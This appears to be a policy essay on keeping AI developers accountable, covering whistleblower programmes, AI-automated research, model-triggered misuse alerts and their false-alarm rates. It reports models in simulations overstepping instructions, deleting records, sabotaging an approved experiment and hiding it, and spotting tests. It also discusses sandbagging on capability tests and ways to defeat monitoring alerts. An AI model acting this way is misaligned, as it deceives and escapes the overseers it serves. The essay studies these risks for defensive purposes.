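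For AI, requiring employees to always report internally first would be dangerous, because it would warn an executive who was planning to abuse a model. The exceptions in the chips bill are a better approach, since they let compliance staff seek an award without waiting if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation.

The other common criticism is that rewards attract worthless claims, but evidence from the False Claims Act suggests that higher rewards did not make suits worse on average. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose under the Act, the share of suits ending in a settlement increased by 3%, and the share that the Justice Department chose to join by 3.2%. Both shares would probably have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly worthless. The SEC has received 24,980 tips in a year, and its whistleblower office has had only 30 to 50 employees to sort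 them, but a large number of tips does not mean that rewards lowered their average quality.

Investigations also became 36.5% longer. Dey and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was more valuable, though it also made each case more expensive. According to *Benefits of whistleblower programs outweigh costs* (2014), a study co-authored by the finance professor Gerald Martin found that cases involving whistleblowers take nearly ten months longer, but concluded that the benefits outweigh the costs.

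This problem would be harder for an AI office. An SEC investigator can check a suspicious sale against bank records, but checking a claim that a model has a hidden loyalty might take one of the few qualified people weeks. Offering rewards would be a mistake if the office didn't have those people, because it could receive more tips than it could read and miss an important one.

A further worry is that payment might weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting.

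### Is protection enough by itself?

Protecting whistleblowers without paying them has a weaker record. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, although their data ended only two years after the Act passed.

One reason may be that workers seldom won. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the act's first three years. Workers won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of those that went to appeal. Some losing workers may have had weak claims, so the figures do not show how much retaliation went unpunished. They are still a reason for concern about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also send workers to the Labor Department first.

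Dey and colleagues offer the best evidence on what happens to employees who report wrongdoing. The employee reported no retaliation in only 21% of their cases, and companies dismissed the whistleblower in more than a third. They estimated that whistleblowers had a lasting income loss of up to $6,500 a year compared with similar colleagues, based on typical incomes in the neighbourhoods where the whistleblowers lived. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years. It would cover about three months for an engineer losing $500,000 a year in shares.

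### Inside AI companies

None of these studies is about AI developers. Beri and Baker's most recent case dates from 2020, and they knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, which was mainly theoretical. Applying the results to AI therefore involves some guesswork, particularly about whether rewards would motivate people who are already rich.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports that employees of American listed companies made through internal hotlines and similar systems. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This may be because they fixed problems early, or because staff at well-run companies trust the hotline. Either way, an AI company that receives many internal reports is not necessarily more dangerous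 than one that receives none.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. A written policy does not show that staff trust it or that managers act on what they hear. To judge whether they do, outsiders would need to know how many reports a company received, how many it investigated and what it changed as a result. An outside body could also survey staff anonymously about whether they had seen a danger and kept quiet, which would add the people missing from Beri and Baker's cases.

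In at least one public case, speaking out changed an AI company's practice. OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees' vested shares, but only after press coverage, and the change concerned employment contracts, not the training or release of a model. In another case, OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings about model testing. Successful warnings are harder to find than ignored ones, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to tell a journalist.

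More evidence should come from California. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to produce a yearly anonymised summary of the reports received from covered employees. There may be few reports, because the act covers so few employees.

A programme's effectiveness also depends on how many people know about the wrongdoing. For this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but unclear in their effectiveness. Suppose each person who knows about the wrongdoing has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If only three know, it is 27%, and a reward that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise it to only 49%.

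## Oversight when AI does most of the work inside a developer

Handing employees' work to AI also leaves fewer people who could report wrongdoing. Every measure described so far depends partly on staff who can see what their company is doing and are free to refuse to take part or report it. An auditor may learn of a missing log only from an employee, and a regulator relies on staff for an honest account of what a model can do. If AI agents do the work, those employees may have left, or may be supervising too many agents to notice a problem.

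AI agents may also refuse less often than people do. Earlier experiments suggested that people ask AI agents for profitable misconduct more often than they ask other people, and that the agents comply more often. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues had 600 people tell a human or an AI agent how much to prioritize profit over accuracy when reporting the roll of a die. False reports could cost a charity money, and the charity lost more when AI did the reporting. A dice game is very different from a coup, but it involves the same kind of refusal.

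### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Here, leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

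Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks, which it drew from its internal records for July and sorted into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company was also preparing to go public that autumn, so it had a commercial reason to make Claude look capable.

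The 26% figure does not measure how well staff still understand the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking both how far automation has gone and whether oversight keeps pace with it. In an early sign of strain, human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in a hurry has a reason to cut that review, even though it is one of the ways an employee might notice something strange.

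The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. A secret project that once needed 300 people might then need three, so it would be much less likely to include anyone willing to report it. Forethought therefore wants employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, with different human teams in charge of different stages. That would slow the work, so a company under pressure from rivals might not keep it up.

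### AI systems that report misuse

AI could take over part of the whistleblower's role. Forethought wants developers to set up their models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, and calls this AI whistleblowing.

An essay on the same idea, *AIs as Whistleblowers*, covers a wider range of misconduct. In its main example, an agent is improving the software that trains a company's models when it finds that an outside account can access unreleased models. The agent discovers that the employee who gave it the task set this up and also switched off the alarms for unauthorised access. It reports the employee without telling him.

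Models already occasionally do something like this without being asked. In May 2025 Willison repeated a test called SnitchBench, in which a model reads a drug company's internal files. One model wrote a report warning that the company had recorded at least 102 serious adverse events but was disclosing only 15 to the regulator.

The same model can react differently to the same task. In a test described in *Why did my model do that*, a model was asked to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes added a warning to the email, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes improved the email as instructed.

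*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports the same inconsistency in a simulated fraud. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. In one run, the model sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and later deleted the $35,000 payment from the records. It refused only when the founder asked it to falsify board minutes. In another run, it passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer and, after the founder had told it to stop, warned the investors not to rely on the figure.

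Models that act on their own judgment can also undermine honest employers. In a simulated project at Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to a training experiment that its managers had approved. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Most of the other models sometimes interfered openly but never hid it. Lynch and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures and consider 20 runs too few to rank the models.

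Anthropic does not want its models to report wrongdoing on their own initiative. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, Anthropic calls this "unintended behavior" and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might also see apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing. OpenAI, in its model specification, asks models to communicate the side effects of their own actions, such as deleting a user's files, but this is different from reporting someone else. According to Lynch and colleagues, Google has not published a comparable specification for Gemini.

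Anthropic's caution makes sense for models that customers use, but a developer could create an official reporting channel for models it deploys internally. Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's model specification, Claude should not deceive the people and companies it works for. A report through a channel the company had approved in advance would fit that rule much better than a secret message to a journalist.

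### Designing an alert

A narrow trigger is easier to justify than a general duty to report misconduct. The alert could fire when someone asks a model to plant a secret loyalty, do badly on a capability test or break into a government network. *AIs as Whistleblowers* would add theft, sabotage and breaches of the company's safety framework. That would catch more misconduct, but a model often lacks the context to judge what it sees. For example, a model might notice that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. If it checked the records before reporting this, it might find that two senior engineers had approved replacing them with better ones.

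Even a well-designed trigger would miss some plots. Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup resemble legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may emerge only over many sessions.

The company's own investigators can handle an alert about a junior employee, because they know the context and can protect trade secrets. An alert about the chief executive should go to people he can't dismiss. If it went to an outside auditor, a state attorney general and legislators from more than one party at the same time, no single recipient could suppress it.

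Letting a model email anyone it chose would be reckless, given how inconsistently models behaved in the tests. It might leak secrets or be fooled by documents that someone forged to frame a colleague. A safer design would let the model only raise a flag. Separate software would then send the transcript to a fixed list of recipients, who would decide what to do.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open what a model should do if someone has blocked the channel. To detect this, the auditor could submit fake requests for help with a coup at random times and investigate if no alert arrives. The model would then never have to find its own way to contact outsiders.

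The model also needs a way to keep its suspicions from the suspect, who could otherwise destroy the evidence. The essay suggests giving the model a private workspace. But a model with harmful goals could use it to plan, so reviewers and monitoring systems should be able to read everything in it.

Finally, the alert would be useless against a chief executive who could switch it off alone. Turning it off should require consent from both the board and the outside auditor, and its recipients should automatically be told of any change to it. Companies have little commercial reason to accept such limits, so a law would probably have to require them.

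### The false-alarm problem

Real plots should be so rare that even a very accurate alert system would usually be wrong when it raised an alert. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's models handle 10 million sessions a day, and that one session a day is a real attempt to get help with a coup. The system catches 90% of real attempts and gives one false alarm per 100,000 sessions. There would then be about 100 false alerts for each true one. If each took two hours to check, checking them all would take 25 people working full time. If a real attempt came only once a year, there would be about 40,000 false alerts for each true one.

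Anthropic already monitors its agents on roughly this scale. The system that reviews their past actions flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of these reach a person, according to Mint. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies that it examines 7 to 14 million a day. In the illustration, staff would face 700 false alerts a week. If they could read only 50 alerts a week, chosen at random, a true alert would have about a 7% chance of being read. Ranking the alerts by seriousness would improve that chance.

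The table shows two ways to reduce the problem on a day with one real attempt. One is to add a second check that catches 90% of the real attempts it sees and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. The other is to apply the alert only to the 10,000 sessions in which a user can change a model's training or direct a lot of compute.

| Design | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
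| Alert on all 10 million sessions | 100 | 0.9% |
| The same, with a second check | 1 | 45% |
| Alert on 10,000 high-risk sessions only | 0.1 | 90% |

The second check works this well only if its mistakes are independent of the first's, which is unlikely if both use copies of the same model. Limiting the alert to high-risk sessions looks more promising, because someone would need such a session to plant a secret loyalty or train a hidden model. But the alert would then miss someone using an ordinary account to plan a propaganda campaign. A plotter could also provoke hundreds of false alerts on the day he acted, so investigators should treat a sudden flood of alerts as suspicious in itself.

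### One case through all the measures

Suppose a chief executive learns that his company's newest model can do most AI research without people. He tells two colleagues, instructs the model to do badly on capability tests, and reserves 5% of the company's compute for it under the label "infrastructure". AI agents do all the work. At a company the size of OpenAI in December 2025, 5% of compute would be about 85,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the number of chips in the El Capitan supercomputer.

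The compute is the hardest part to hide. A breakdown of compute by project would reveal chips whose use nobody outside the group could explain, but no current law requires such a breakdown. The company must send California regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, but the chief executive could leave the model out of them, and the state would find out only if somebody told it.

Embedded evaluators might do better. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. But if ordinary employees can't see the project, evaluators with similar access may not see it either. A data-centre engineer might notice that the chips were busy, but SB 53 would probably not protect her if she reported it. The model would have the clearest evidence, because the order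 to do badly on tests would set off the alert.

Most of these measures would only inform someone who could act. Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments must play a larger role. A rule requiring several people to approve any large use of compute, as Forethought suggests for AI research, would be the most direct obstacle to the chief executive's plan. He would have to explain the project to someone outside his group before it could start. Once the plan was known, the board could dismiss him, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

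If the president had agreed to protect the project in return for first use of the model, the Commerce Secretary would be unlikely to suspend it, and reports to federal agencies would go to people who answer to one of the plotters. Officials could also classify the project, which would shut out auditors and leave whistleblowers with little protection.

| Measure | Could it reveal the plan? | Could it stop the plan? | If the government is a partner |
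|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to models and compute | Unlikely, since outsiders get only the models the company offers | No, but others would be better able to defend themselves | Officials could favour users who will not object |
| Disclosure rules | Yes, if they cover compute by project | Not directly | Fails unless states or opposition legislators also get the reports |
| Outside audits | Yes, if auditors can see every model and all compute records | Not directly | Fails if officials classify the project |
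| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if someone outside the group notices | Not directly | Weak for classified work |
| AI alerts | Yes, if he can't switch them off | Only if the model also refuses the work | Works only if some recipients are outside the executive |
| Approval by several people for large compute use | Yes, because he has to ask | Yes, if one of them is independent | May survive if independent directors must approve |

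In this version, the best remaining checks are people neither the president nor the chief executive can fire, such as state attorneys general, judges and opposition members of Congress. Rival developers could help if they had similar models. Forethought also recommends a contract that would let the company and the government veto each other's dangerous projects, but it would not help here because both would want this project to continue.

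### Checks that work too slowly

These people might still act too late. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought doubted that checks and balances that evolved at human speed over centuries would work at AI speed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was much of the reason. METR also estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. An auditor who visited once a year would therefore have about twice as much change to review at each visit.

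METR's estimate may exaggerate the change, because the speed-up might apply only to tasks that software can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

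In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without knowing when it happened. Limits on what human researchers may do become much less effective once AI can do the research. Deleting a dangerous model may not help, because a government might be unable to prove to other states that no copies remain. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now to ban training above a set amount of compute and to move AI chips into monitored data centres.

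This would let governments act before anyone had trained a dangerous model. But it would also give them far more control over compute, which would be dangerous if the president were one of the plotters. Requiring several independent people to approve large projects before they start would also allow early intervention, without putting all the chips under one authority.

### When the people being watched control the training

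The chief executive could also defeat an AI alert without switching it off, by training the model not to report his own requests while still reporting everyone else's. If automated researchers did the work, he might need no human help. The auditor's fake requests would catch this only if they appeared to come from him, and even then a model that could recognise a test might raise the alert, which would hide the tampering. In 12 of 20 runs of the Google DeepMind simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced text saying that the situation might be a test.

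Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. Checking the model against it later would reveal whether someone had altered the weights, but not whether the model had a secret loyalty from the start. To check for that, auditors would also need to see the training data and code. They would have to start before AI took over most of the research, because each generation of models could pass a secret loyalty to the next.

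Another company's model could monitor the agents instead, since the chief executive would not control its training. He would still control the computers the agents ran on, so the monitoring model would need a direct feed of the agents' activity that he could not edit.
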